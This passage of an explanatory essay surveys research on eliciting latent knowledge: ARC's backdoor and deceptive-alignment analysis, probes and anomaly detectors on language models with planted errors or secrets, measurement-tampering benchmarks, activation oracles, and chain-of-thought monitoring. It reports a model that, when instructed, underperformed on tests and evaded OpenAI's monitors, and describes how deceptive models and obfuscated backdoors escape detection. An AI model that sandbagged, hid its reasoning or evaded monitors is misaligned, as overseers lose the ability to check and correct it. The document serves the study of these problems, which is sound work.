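The defender can win by relearning the function. Suppose d is 1,000 and the attacker has changed one input in ten million. The defender takes 100,000 random inputs, runs the suspicious function on them, and uses the results to predict what the original function would output on the input in question. The sample has at most a 1 percent chance of including a changed input. If it doesn't include one, a good learning method predicts the original output wrongly at most about 1 percent of the time. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the vote differs from the suspicious function's output on that input.

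The same idea still works for a defender limited to polynomial time if the class is efficiently learnable. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which can express about as much as neural networks can. The attacker starts with a function that looks random to anyone without a secret key, changes its output only at the trigger, and obfuscates the result.

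Some classes of functions are also easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, in which each answer determines the next question. If all inputs are equally likely, a defender can protect a polynomial-size decision tree in the time it takes to run the tree once. The defender does this by examining the tree's structure, without relearning the function, which is a small example of what ARC hopes to do with networks.

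### What the backdoor results mean for deceptive alignment

A deceptively aligned model resembles a model with a backdoor, where training is the attacker and the trigger is a sign that the model can get away with misbehaving. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains why the positive results about backdoors mostly don't apply to deceptive alignment. The relearning strategy works against backdoors because a fresh sample probably misses a random trigger, but a deceptive model's trigger isn't random, since the model reasons about when to misbehave. Training a new model from scratch could also produce the same deception.

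The negative result is harder to dismiss, because the attacker beats efficient defenders even though the random trigger is a large handicap. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything as exact as the cryptographic construction, but most trained networks are already hard for researchers to understand, so ARC treats obfuscation as a possible practical problem.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to record a network's structure as it forms during training. In the cryptographic construction, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily find the backdoor. Developers are in a better position than a defender who sees only the finished function, because they can observe every step that produced the model. ARC suspects that an adversary could defeat any method that does less.

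This assumes that explaining a step is about as easy as taking it. ARC argued for this by imagining a model that improves through random local changes. If the change in the explanation is never larger than the change in the model, a random search should find both at about the same rate. But explanations can be larger than what they explain. The rules of the Game of Life take perhaps 200 bits to write down, while the reason for some regularity might be a particular pattern of 250 cells.

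Gliders suggest a possible solution. They can explain a regularity across many random grids only if they often arise by chance. A search for patterns that uses as much computation as the model uses to simulate random cells should therefore find them too. ARC called the general claim plausible because ARC knew of no clear counterexample, which isn't strong evidence.

The plan also assumes that developers have monitored training from the beginning. Matolcsi imagined ARC taking its finished method to a company that now only retrains an old base model. The company might have to train a new base model from scratch, and he thought ARC accepted that this could be fatal. The same problem would arise if someone merged in weights from elsewhere, because the record wouldn't include their training history.

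### Deciding what to explain

Matolcsi doubts that a full record of training would be enough. A search for explanations has limited resources, and somebody has to decide how to allocate them. He calls this problem capacity allocation, and in 2025 he thought ARC had no solution to it.

An explanation can take some facts as given, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack". But if the search for explanations can take any regularity as given, it might also accept "the model behaves well when people ask it to", which would make the explanation useless for detecting deception.

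If the search accepts too few explanations, it could waste its whole budget looking for better ones. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. An explanation that derived both from gravity would be better by most standards. But to find it, the search would have to rediscover Newton's theory, which the model doesn't know. The search could do an unlimited amount of such work before reaching anything relevant to safety.

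Deception makes the choice harder, because a search for whatever best explains performance can miss a plot that doesn't affect performance. ARC considered starting from a slow but trustworthy detector of catastrophes, treating the model and the detector as a single system, and explaining why that system almost never reports a catastrophe. This should direct the search to the parts of the model that matter, but according to Matolcsi, nobody knew how to trace relevance back through the detector.

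One reply was that the search could copy gradient descent, which already determines which facts a network memorizes and which it derives from others. But gradient descent only has to do this for things that affect performance. Matolcsi pointed out that the search would have to pick out the plot from countless things that don't affect performance.

One of ARC's researchers said the best reason for the work was a more modest goal than the full plan, namely a formal theory of explanations that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. Such a theory would probably be useful for something. Matolcsi answered that even this theory would need to handle facts learned from data. After discussing it with others, the researcher agreed that any realistic use in alignment would involve such facts.

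Christiano, who evidently wrote the 2026 comment, gave a bolder answer. ARC now aims to explain everything about a system that consists only of computation, rather than choosing what to explain. If a chess program is 96.2 percent less likely to win after losing its queen, ARC should be able to estimate this from the weights more accurately than by playing many games. ARC may take facts as given only if they describe the data the model receives.

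On this view, a model with a trillion weights should have a single explanation of about a trillion numbers that helps answer typical questions about the model. A question that takes n bits to state may need another n bits of advice. The explanation can omit unimportant details, because an estimator with more time can work them out. Only simple facts about the data count as given. "Obama follows Barack" is simple enough, but "the data are such that this model always behaves well" is not, because it is about as complicated as the model.

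This removes the need to ration explanations and leaves ARC less room for excuses, as the commenter points out. The commenter admits that it also makes the task much more ambitious. Matolcsi worried that ARC couldn't find the right parts of an explanation, and ARC now proposes to find all of them. Someone still has to choose which facts about the data to learn, and the commenter accepts that a version of the allocation problem remains there. Matolcsi thanked the commenter but said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond. In 2025 he had put the full plan's chance of working at about zero, and he thought his colleagues usually said 10 to 20 percent.

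### How much of the difficulty comes from the worst case

One commenter on ARC's 2024 overview of its research thought it was useful to ask which parts of a network one can treat as independent or as noise, but questioned ARC's decision to make this the foundation of a plan for all of alignment. The commenter saw little evidence that it could support such a plan, and compared it to Wolfram's hope of basing physics on cellular automata, systems like the Game of Life that can be interesting without being the basis of physics.

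The commenter wanted ARC to improve the statistical assumptions that researchers already make about networks, and to test those assumptions on real networks. ARC had no proposal, for example, for what to treat as random in the part of an image model that recognizes the texture of a cat's fur.

Hilton, who wrote the overview, called this probably the best criticism he had read since the work on explanations began, and didn't claim to have fully answered it. He was comfortable defending the search for a mathematical notion of explanation, but was less attached to ARC's particular versions and thought ARC had focused too much on the most specific ones in the past. He wanted ARC to persuade sceptics with concrete results but also to keep acting on its own convictions.

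The commenter then distinguished robust methods from methods that assume nothing. A method that requires some number inside a network to be exactly zero will fail after the slightest change, but one that only requires the number to be small can survive many changes, and training might be unable to break it without a large and noticeable effect on the network. Much of modern physics relies on assumptions of the second kind. The commenter expected theorists who studied systems close to real ones to find simpler and more useful mathematics than those who allowed for anything.

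This is a good argument against treating obfuscation as decisive. The impossibility result covers all polynomial-size circuits, and nobody has shown that gradient descent produces the circuits that cause trouble. Decision trees are much easier to explain. ARC has moved some way in this direction. Its successful estimates concern typical random networks, and it hopes that advice about a trained network's structure will make that network look typical too.

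But a more modest standard wouldn't remove all the difficulties. The model that knows about apples and the Moon is ordinary, and so are the deep random networks on which every published method still fails. A robust assumption about structure might also fail in the case that matters most. If developers penalize every plot they can see, training favours plots they can't see, and the commenter only hopes that such a change would be noticeable.

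ARC thought most of the expected benefit of its work would come from something less than a complete worst-case solution, such as algorithms that find explanations in practice, or a precise goal against which people who study networks could measure their progress. It also argued that turning a philosophical problem into a well-defined search would be an advance even if the search proved too hard in some cases. Developers who relied on that search would still need a reason to believe it wasn't too hard for their own model.

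## What experiments on trained models show

ARC wants methods that would work on any network. Since 2022, other researchers have worked on the narrower question of whether people can look inside an existing language model and read facts that its answers don't reveal. They began without a definition of an agent or ARC's notion of an explanation.

Each layer of a language model turns every word of the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Many of the experiments use a probe, a small classifier that takes these activations and computes, for example, the probability that a statement is true. A linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, is a very simple reporter in ELK's terms.

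### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to train a probe without giving it any correct answers. If this worked, it could help with ELK, where nobody can label the hard cases. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

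1. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run the model on both versions and record the activations. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't just detect the last word.
3. Train the probe to output probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the two versions are true, by making this loss as small as possible:

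   [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 every time. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions, but left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the same questions. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Asking the models directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer gave 67.2 percent. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7 percent.

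Another experiment started each prompt with several wrong answers to try to make the models answer badly. Most of the models weren't much affected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. CCS stayed accurate on that model, going from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This suggests that the model still had the information when it answered wrongly, though the evidence comes from a single model.

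Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss can't single out truth. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an odd number of letters. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so a probe that tracks this property gives p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1. Its loss is zero even though its answer, that cats are not mammals, is false.

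The proof shows only that such probes exist, and training might still find the one that tracks truth. So Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. They gave it movie reviews and added "Banana" to half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS and two similar methods did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word perfectly.

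In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the tone of the review. In another, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave the same wrong answers about companies, though they were accurate on other topics. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may not have been tracking Alice's beliefs. When the prompt stated her opinion, for example, a probe could have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.

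This is close to the problem of the human simulator. A human observer's beliefs would also be consistent, so a search for consistent answers doesn't favor the model's knowledge over them. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods of this kind to have the same problem, because representing what many different people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Probes trained on correct answers worked well in all their experiments, but somebody had to supply those answers.

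### Models with planted errors

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether a probe trained on easy questions would still identify the correct answers to hard ones. They trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular mistake if it contained "Bob". For example, they learned to answer in "Bob" prompts that a city is in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is east, and that a sum is right if its first digit is one too high.

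The most important test trained a probe on Alice's easy questions and applied it to Bob's hard ones. The model's answers to Alice's questions are correct, so during training the probe could learn either to find the correct answer or to predict what the model would say. Only Bob's questions distinguish these, much as the perfect false picture distinguishes ARC's two reporters.

Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by its AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. On average, their best method scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained to give Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained and tested on Alice's hard questions scored about 0.87. The best method recovered about three quarters of the difference between those two scores, although its training data didn't include Bob's name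 or any hard questions.

Probes on the middle layers worked best, while those on later layers sometimes reproduced Bob's mistakes. CCS recovered 54 percent of the difference when Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy questions. The main attraction of CCS is that it needs no labels, so they could also train it on all the questions, but it then recovered only 15 percent.

These results are good evidence that a model can give a wrong answer while representing the correct one simply enough for a linear probe to read, which was not obvious in advance.

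### Detecting tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns ARC's vault into short computer programs. Each program starts with a list that contains a diamond. A protector and a robber then change the list, and three measurements check how shiny its contents are, how hard they are, and whether the printed description mentions a diamond. In one example, the protector adds a rock as hard as the diamond and rewrites the other two checks. The robber then takes the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate that it is there.

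The researchers, most of them at Redwood Research, trained a small model to predict the measurements, then looked for ways to tell real successes from faked ones. They had a trusted set of simple programs without tampering and a larger set in which about a tenth of the cases were fakes, but they didn't let themselves know which. They also built three similar datasets, one from stories about an AI with a profit target, one from edited pieces of text, and one from computer functions with tests.

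One of their best methods uses cases where the measurements disagree. These may be failed attempts at tampering, so a probe trained to recognize them might also recognize successful ones. ARC's pressure plate under the diamond relies on a similar comparison. On the stories and the edited texts, the method did clearly better than training a model on the trusted measurements, but much worse than a probe trained on the true answers.

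Four methods beat the simple ones on the diamond programs, though the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to the probe trained on the true answers. None of the new methods helped on the functions dataset. This failure matters because Roger and colleagues consider that dataset the closest to a problem that developers will soon face. But it isn't clear how much the failure shows about tampering, because their models could barely predict the test results.

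Other researchers have tried anomaly detection. Mallen and colleagues recorded how their probes responded to Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case was from the average. For a single number with average μ and standard deviation σ, this distance is

|x − μ| / σ

and a more general formula handles many numbers that vary together. The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of about 0.95.

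Part of this success may have come from a flaw in the test. Every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well by flagging prompts without it. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, David Johnston, Arkajyoti Chakraborty and Nora Belrose used 16 names for people who answer like Alice and 16 for people who answer like Bob. They gave their detectors only four of the Alice-like names before the test, and used different names in the test. This made detection harder on most tasks, and much harder on some.

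They tried many detectors on two models of similar size, Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. These are the AUROC scores on three tasks:

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Tone of reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

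The columns for the best detector make detection look easier than it is, because nobody could have picked that detector without knowing the answers. On the population task, the model had to say whether a city had more than 30,000 people. The easy questions were about big cities and the hard ones about small towns, so Alice's correct answer changed from always "yes" to always "no". A detector had to accept this harmless change and still flag Bob's mistakes. Detectors could do this on Mistral but not on Llama, even though Llama had learned to answer differently for the two kinds of names.

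EleutherAI, which ran these tests, called the results on Llama discouraging. Detection worked well when the average activations for Alice and Bob were far apart, and on Llama they were closer together. If these averages are generally closer in better models, simple detectors will get worse as models improve, but two models are too few to show a trend.

Unlike ARC's proposed version, these detectors don't explain why the model normally gives its answer. Some came a little closer by estimating how the answer would change if parts of the network were altered, but they did slightly worse overall than detectors that used only activations. The mixed results are therefore little evidence about whether ARC's idea would work if somebody could find the explanations, but they do show that measuring how unusual a model's activations are is not a reliable substitute.

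### Secrets, and models that read other models

By 2025 researchers were training models to keep secrets. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to hint at a particular word without ever saying it. The word didn't appear in the training data or the prompt, so the model had to work it out from the hints it learned to give. The researchers recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internals. One of their tools, the logit lens, uses the activations at a middle layer to show which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

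They then made the task harder in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), training three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for instance, writes replies that fit a female user but claims not to know the user's gender. Many of the techniques for uncovering the secret beat simple baselines. In all three families, the most effective techniques involved writing the beginning of the model's answer and letting the model continue, which requires no access to the weights.

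A more ambitious approach is to train one model to describe another's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a language model to answer questions in ordinary English about the original's activations. They trained the copy on about a million examples, then used it to examine versions of the original that had been trained further. Training took 10 hours on one graphics processor for a model with 8 billion weights, so such an oracle would easily meet ARC's demand that a method be competitive.

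An oracle also resembles ARC's reporter more than a probe does, because people can ask it almost anything. It shares some of the reporter's problems too. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists invented answers, vague answers, and having no way to check that an answer reflects what the activations contain. The paper also describes a subtler problem: an oracle can reconstruct the text that the model was reading and answer from that text alone. It would then be right whenever the text contained the answer, but it would tell people nothing they couldn't have learned by reading the text. The human simulator makes the same mistake when it answers from the video.

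Better training data and activations from several layers may reduce these faults. But training can also introduce new ones. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. Its experiments include oracles trained on activations from models with a secret word. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second personality inside the model, in the hope that it can report what the main one doesn't.

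*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a tool for finding concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The lens measures how an activation affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026).

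Gurnee and colleagues compare the concepts found this way to a "global workspace", a term from a theory of consciousness. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the idea with a person who can describe a plan to go shopping but not the circuits that control their breathing. Dehaene and Naccache's *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) comments on the work from the perspective of neuroscience. They had exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers while the work was still changing, so their commentary is not a fully independent check.

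Whether a model is conscious doesn't matter for ELK. If a model has the concept "the diamond is gone" ready to put into words, a tool like this might reveal it even when the model writes something else. But the same comparison suggests a limit, because most of the model's processing happens outside this workspace. In ARC's worst case, the predictor represents the theft only in that outside processing, or in terms that no human word fits.

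### When nobody can check the answer

In nearly all of these tests, the experimenters know the right answer and have planted the error, the secret or the tampering themselves. Mallen and colleagues point out that they have to, because otherwise they couldn't measure whether a method worked. The "hard" questions in Mallen and colleagues' own test are therefore about small towns or large numbers, and people can still look up the answers, whereas ELK is about facts that nobody can check.

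This matters because a probe that had only learned what a well-informed person would say would also correct all of Bob's mistakes. It would score the same as a probe that had learned the truth, just as ARC's two reporters have the same loss in training.

The planted behaviour is also simple. The name Bob in the prompt triggers one model's mistakes, and another model was trained to conceal a single word. A model that deliberately tried to evade a detector would probably be harder to catch. An experimenter who planted a secret can keep trying methods until one finds it, but a developer who finds nothing wouldn't know whether to keep looking.

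None of the experimenters needed a theory of agency to get their results. Farquhar and colleagues set aside the debate about whether language models "know" things and needed only that something in the weights leads to consistently successful predictions. This supports ARC's decision to start with concrete facts and leave definitions for later.

But the Alice experiments raised the question of whose belief a probe has found, which more labels won't easily settle. Farquhar and colleagues write that there is currently no well-defined way to establish what a model knows, as opposed to what people think it knows. The question also arises in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), where researchers ask an activation oracle whether a model "believes" that it is being tested or is in real use. They put the two options in both orders, in case the oracle favours the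 last one it reads. To check the answer, they have to decide what in the model would make it true, whereas they could check an answer about cats against the world. A theory of belief might help with that, though it wouldn't have to be a theory of ideal agents.

### The case for needing neither theory

Some researchers think better experiments and oversight will be enough. Jan Leike, for example, argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step. On this view, people have to notice when a model misbehaves, correct it, and check that the correction worked. They can do this without finding everything the model knows and without a general account of goals or explanations.

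Recent results support this. The most effective way to uncover secrets in the 2025 experiments was a simple trick with the model's answers. Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI tested monitoring it in 24 environments and found this far more effective than monitoring the model's actions and answers alone. It also reported that models before GPT-6 Astra had trouble controlling what they wrote in their chain of thought, which made it harder for them to hide anything.

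OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, contains perhaps the best current evidence for the view. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also better at respecting security boundaries and staying within the scope of its task. OpenAI credits changes throughout training, from the choice of data to the way it grades the model's work. Astra is more capable than Sol, and OpenAI made it better aligned by these measures without first defining an agent.

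But the same document reports that Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than Sol's. The model's system card, quoted by The Stack, calls the overall change a "substantial decrease". Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating. According to Forkast, its score for this kind of control rose from 16.1 to 60.9 percent. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on tests deliberately, it could do so without the monitors noticing, and when told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors.

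These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that Astra does this of its own accord. OpenAI also found no sign that the model hides a second message inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and thinks this may limit evasion to tasks that need little reasoning. Still, the decrease in monitorability makes the drop in flags in the simulation harder to interpret. If the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, a model that wrote down fewer incriminating thoughts would receive fewer flags even if its aims were no better. The drop may well be mostly real, but it is weaker evidence of better aims than it would be if Astra were as easy to monitor as Sol.

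Before the decrease, several OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. OpenAI now stresses the need for auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's chain of thought. Probes and activation oracles are obvious candidates, so a developer who takes the experimental approach may soon have to rely on tools like these, even when nobody knows the right answer.

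## A method with no known counterexample compared with a theory of ideal agents

A developer who uses a probe or an activation oracle on questions nobody can check needs some other reason to trust the answers. If worst-case research succeeded, the reason would be that people had tried for years to break the method and failed. If agent foundations succeeded, the reason would be a theorem about every system of a certain kind, along with evidence that the developer's model is of that kind.

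| | Worst-case research | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|
| What it would deliver | A training method, with a record of failed attempts to break it | Definitions of terms such as "agent" and "goal", and theorems that use them |
| Who could use it | Engineers who train models, even if they never study the theory | Mainly other researchers, who would use it to design or inspect systems |
| How someone could show it wrong | By describing one plausible case in which it fails | By finding a mistake in a proof or, more often, by showing that real systems don't meet the conditions |
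| What a partial result is worth | A method that fails only in strange cases may still help, and each counterexample warns other builders | A theorem stays true, but may apply to nothing that anyone builds |

In *AGI will probably be deployed by a Moral Maze*, Alex Ray describes agent foundations as an attempt to design a model that people can always read, and ELK as an attempt to translate one that they can't.

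### What a failed search justifies

In a comment on *My research methodology*, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how Christiano's standard compared with others and listed five, from the least to the most demanding:

1. People can tell a story about how the method works.
2. They have looked hard for ways it could fail, and failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome.
3. They have looked hard and can't think of any plausible way it could fail.
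4. They can't think of any way it could fail that is logically and physically possible.
5. They can also write out an argument that it won't fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

Kokotajlo thought that Christiano's standard was "no plausible failure" and that MIRI wanted the written argument. Christiano replied that he saw little difference between plausible and possible failures, because the best remaining failure story should become less plausible as the work goes on. He saw the written argument as a later stage of the same search, when people who have looked long enough without finding a failure story can ask why and try to argue that there can't be one.

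How much a failed search justifies depends on who did the searching. Suppose a method is as likely as not to have a fatal flaw, and anyone who studies a flawed method has a 30 percent chance of finding the flaw. (These numbers are invented.) If two people look and find nothing, the chance that there is a flaw falls from 50 percent to

0.7² / (0.7² + 1) ≈ 0.33

If ten people find nothing, it falls to about 3 percent, assuming they work independently. If they all learned their failure stories from the same few essays, they may all overlook the same flaw, and the last nine searches add very little to the first.

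### The precedent from cryptography

Christiano's best precedent for his way of working is the beginning of modern cryptography. Researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually turned them into precise definitions such as semantic security.

Suppose, for example, that a public-key cipher always turns the same message into the same scrambled text. Anyone can encrypt a message with such a cipher, but only the recipient can decrypt it. An eavesdropper who expects either "attack" or "retreat" can encrypt both words, see which result matches the text she intercepted, and so learn the message without breaking the cipher in the usual sense.

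Semantic security rules out this leak and every other leak like it. Roughly, it requires that the scrambled text tell an efficient eavesdropper nothing about the message except its length. Cryptographers often use an equivalent game:

1. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length.
2. Someone tosses a coin to pick one of them, encrypts it, and shows the attacker the result.
3. The attacker guesses which message it was.

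The cipher is secure if, for every efficient attacker,

P(correct guess) ≤ 1/2 + ε

where ε shrinks faster than one over any power of the key's length. The cipher in the story fails, because the attacker can win every time. ARC's game about backdoors, in which a defender has to recognize a trigger, has much the same form.

Christiano gives zero-knowledge proofs as another example. These convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their inventors worked with intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they could define either.

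So informal stories can lead to good definitions, but cryptographers had help that alignment researchers lack. Anyone who breaks a cipher can prove it by reading a message. Academics, criminals and spy agencies also try to break widely used ciphers, and they are unlikely to share the same blind spots. Very few people try to break alignment strategies. Outsiders entered ARC's ELK contest as builders, and ARC's own researchers judged whether a counterexample defeated each proposal.

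Christiano concedes that the stories are also harder to pin down. A theorist who claims that an algorithm is slow on a particular graph can list every point and link, but nobody can write out a whole world in which an AI deceives people. He thinks algorithm theorists therefore have a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case. He still sees this mostly as a difference of degree, because theorists rarely write out the whole graph and some failure stories can be exact where it matters. For example, a story can specify the formal language a model reasons in and the order in which it searches for proofs.

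He also admitted that most of theoretical computer science gets past this vague stage quickly, which he attributed partly to academics' preference for tractable problems. Since so few people had approached alignment this way, he didn't think the stage had clearly lasted longer than usual.

Failed attacks still matter when definitions are precise. A proof that a public-key cipher is semantically secure normally relies on an assumption, for example that nobody can factor certain large numbers efficiently. People believe such assumptions largely because many experts have tried to refute them and failed. Cryptography therefore also depends on claims with no known counterexample, but these claims are short and exact, and anyone can try to refute them.

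ARC has begun to produce claims of this sort. A mathematician who has never read about the diamond in the vault could try to refute Neyman's conjecture about reversible circuits, and anyone could enter ARC's contest on random networks. The hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection and the claim that a whole training method is safe are still too vague to refute in this way.

### Dangers that nobody has imagined

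Christiano used a short dialogue to answer Wentworth's worry about dangers nobody had thought of, though he said it wasn't a fair summary of Wentworth's view. In the dialogue, a cryptographer notices that existing proposals for secure communication are open to a man-in-the-middle attack, in which an attacker poses as each of two people to the other, gives both of them his own key, and reads the messages he relays. The cryptographer wants to fix this with a better way of distributing keys.

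A sceptic replies that the real problem is how hard security is. In the sceptic's view, the cryptographer is missing unknown attacks by worrying about one known attack, and someone with a true security mindset wouldn't spend time on such minor fixes.

Christiano sides with the cryptographer. He thinks people who are good at security spend most of their time on concrete risks, though he doesn't think distributing keys properly solves security.

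Looking for a method with no known counterexample is a good way to decide what to work on next. It is less helpful for deciding when a system is safe enough to use, because someone who has fixed every known attack may have run out of ideas for new ones. A definition of safety that covers "every efficient attacker" is more useful for that decision, because it includes attackers nobody has imagined as well as the failures someone has described.

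But definitions can miss dangers too. One reader proposed adding a third character to the dialogue, an engineer who builds quantum computers for an intelligence agency. Neither the cryptographer nor the sceptic mentions quantum computers, but a large one could factor numbers quickly and break many ciphers at once. More work on man-in-the-middle attacks would never reveal this danger, because it would come from an assumption about what computers can do.

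### Logical induction

Like a cryptographic definition, a theorem about agents covers cases that nobody has thought of, but only for systems that meet its conditions. One of MIRI's best-known results is a good test of how far such theorems apply to a trained network.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts from the fact that ordinary probability theory can't handle unproved mathematical statements. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from "1 + 1 = 2". Probability theory requires anything that follows from a certainty to be certain, so a perfect Bayesian would have to be sure of the digit without calculating it.

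"Logical Induction" describes a slow process that produces theorems one after another, and a reasoner that announces new probabilities every day. The probabilities serve as prices. Traders may buy or sell shares in a sentence φ at the reasoner's probability for φ, and each share pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can carry out in polynomial time makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

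Suppose a reasoner always gives a 30 percent chance that some distant digit of π is a 7. A trader can sell one share, wait until somebody has calculated the digit, and then do the same with another. Each sale brings in 30 cents, and about one in ten costs the trader a dollar, so the average profit is

$0.30 − 0.1 × $1 = $0.20

The profits grow forever, so this reasoner isn't a logical inductor. A logical inductor's price has to approach 10 percent, unless there is some efficient way to predict the digits.

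Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that meets this criterion, and proved that anything that meets it has many other good properties. Its beliefs become logically consistent in the limit. It learns patterns, such as that a certain program's outputs always fall in a certain range, long before it can check each case. It also learns what it currently believes, without running into the usual paradoxes of self-reference. This is real progress on the problem of a reasoner like Emmy, who can't work out everything that follows from what she knows.

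Logical induction has almost no direct implications for a trained network. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computation and has no method for choosing which questions to work on. Its guarantees hold only in the limit, or after a time for which there are no good bounds.

The last of these limits is the most serious for anyone who wants to apply the theorem. Changing a logical inductor's probabilities on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. A real network gives only finitely many answers, so no record of them could show whether it meets the criterion.

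Christiano has worked on the same kind of uncertainty, and *Logical Induction* cites a proposal he made in 2014. ARC's later estimates of a network's behaviour also deal with it, but they have to reach a given accuracy within a given amount of computation, and people can test whether they do on an actual network. ARC's results cover far less than logical induction does, but failures in its methods are much easier to discover.

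### Capable agents and models of the world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, come closer to trained networks. They work at Google DeepMind rather than in the MIRI tradition, but they take up a question that agent foundations shares, which is whether a capable agent must have a model of its world. They make these assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and some series of actions can lead from any state to any other.
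- The rules of the world never change, and the agent can see its whole state.
- The agent follows a fixed policy, without any randomness.
- For any goal made of at most n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to some other state. Under these assumptions, an outsider can calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with

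|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, a robot might face a sticky door that opens on 70 percent of pushes. An outsider tells it to push the door 100 times, but it must first raise an arm to choose how it wins. If it raises its left arm, it wins if the door opens at most k times, and if it raises its right arm, it wins if the door opens more than k times. A competent robot will raise its right arm when k is 50 and its left arm when k is 90. Its choice switches when k is near 70, so the outsider can estimate the probability by varying k, without seeing the robot push the door.

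The proof uses choices like this one. If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the estimate is within about 0.075 of the truth. The error can be ten times smaller if the agent is equally good at goals with 10,001 steps. An agent that only needs to get its next step right doesn't have to know any of these probabilities, because its choices show at most which action works better, not how well each one works.

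Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover it. They still recovered the world's probabilities with low average error, which shrank as the agent got better at long goals. This suggests that the conclusion can hold even when the strictest assumption fails, at least in a very small world.

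If something similar holds for large networks, a model that can carry out long tasks must have learned a good deal about how its world works, even if nobody trained it to make predictions. This supports one of ELK's starting points, that a capable model has knowledge worth extracting. Richens and colleagues suggest using this knowledge to help people supervise models that know more than they do, and cite the ELK report on the difficulty of extracting it.

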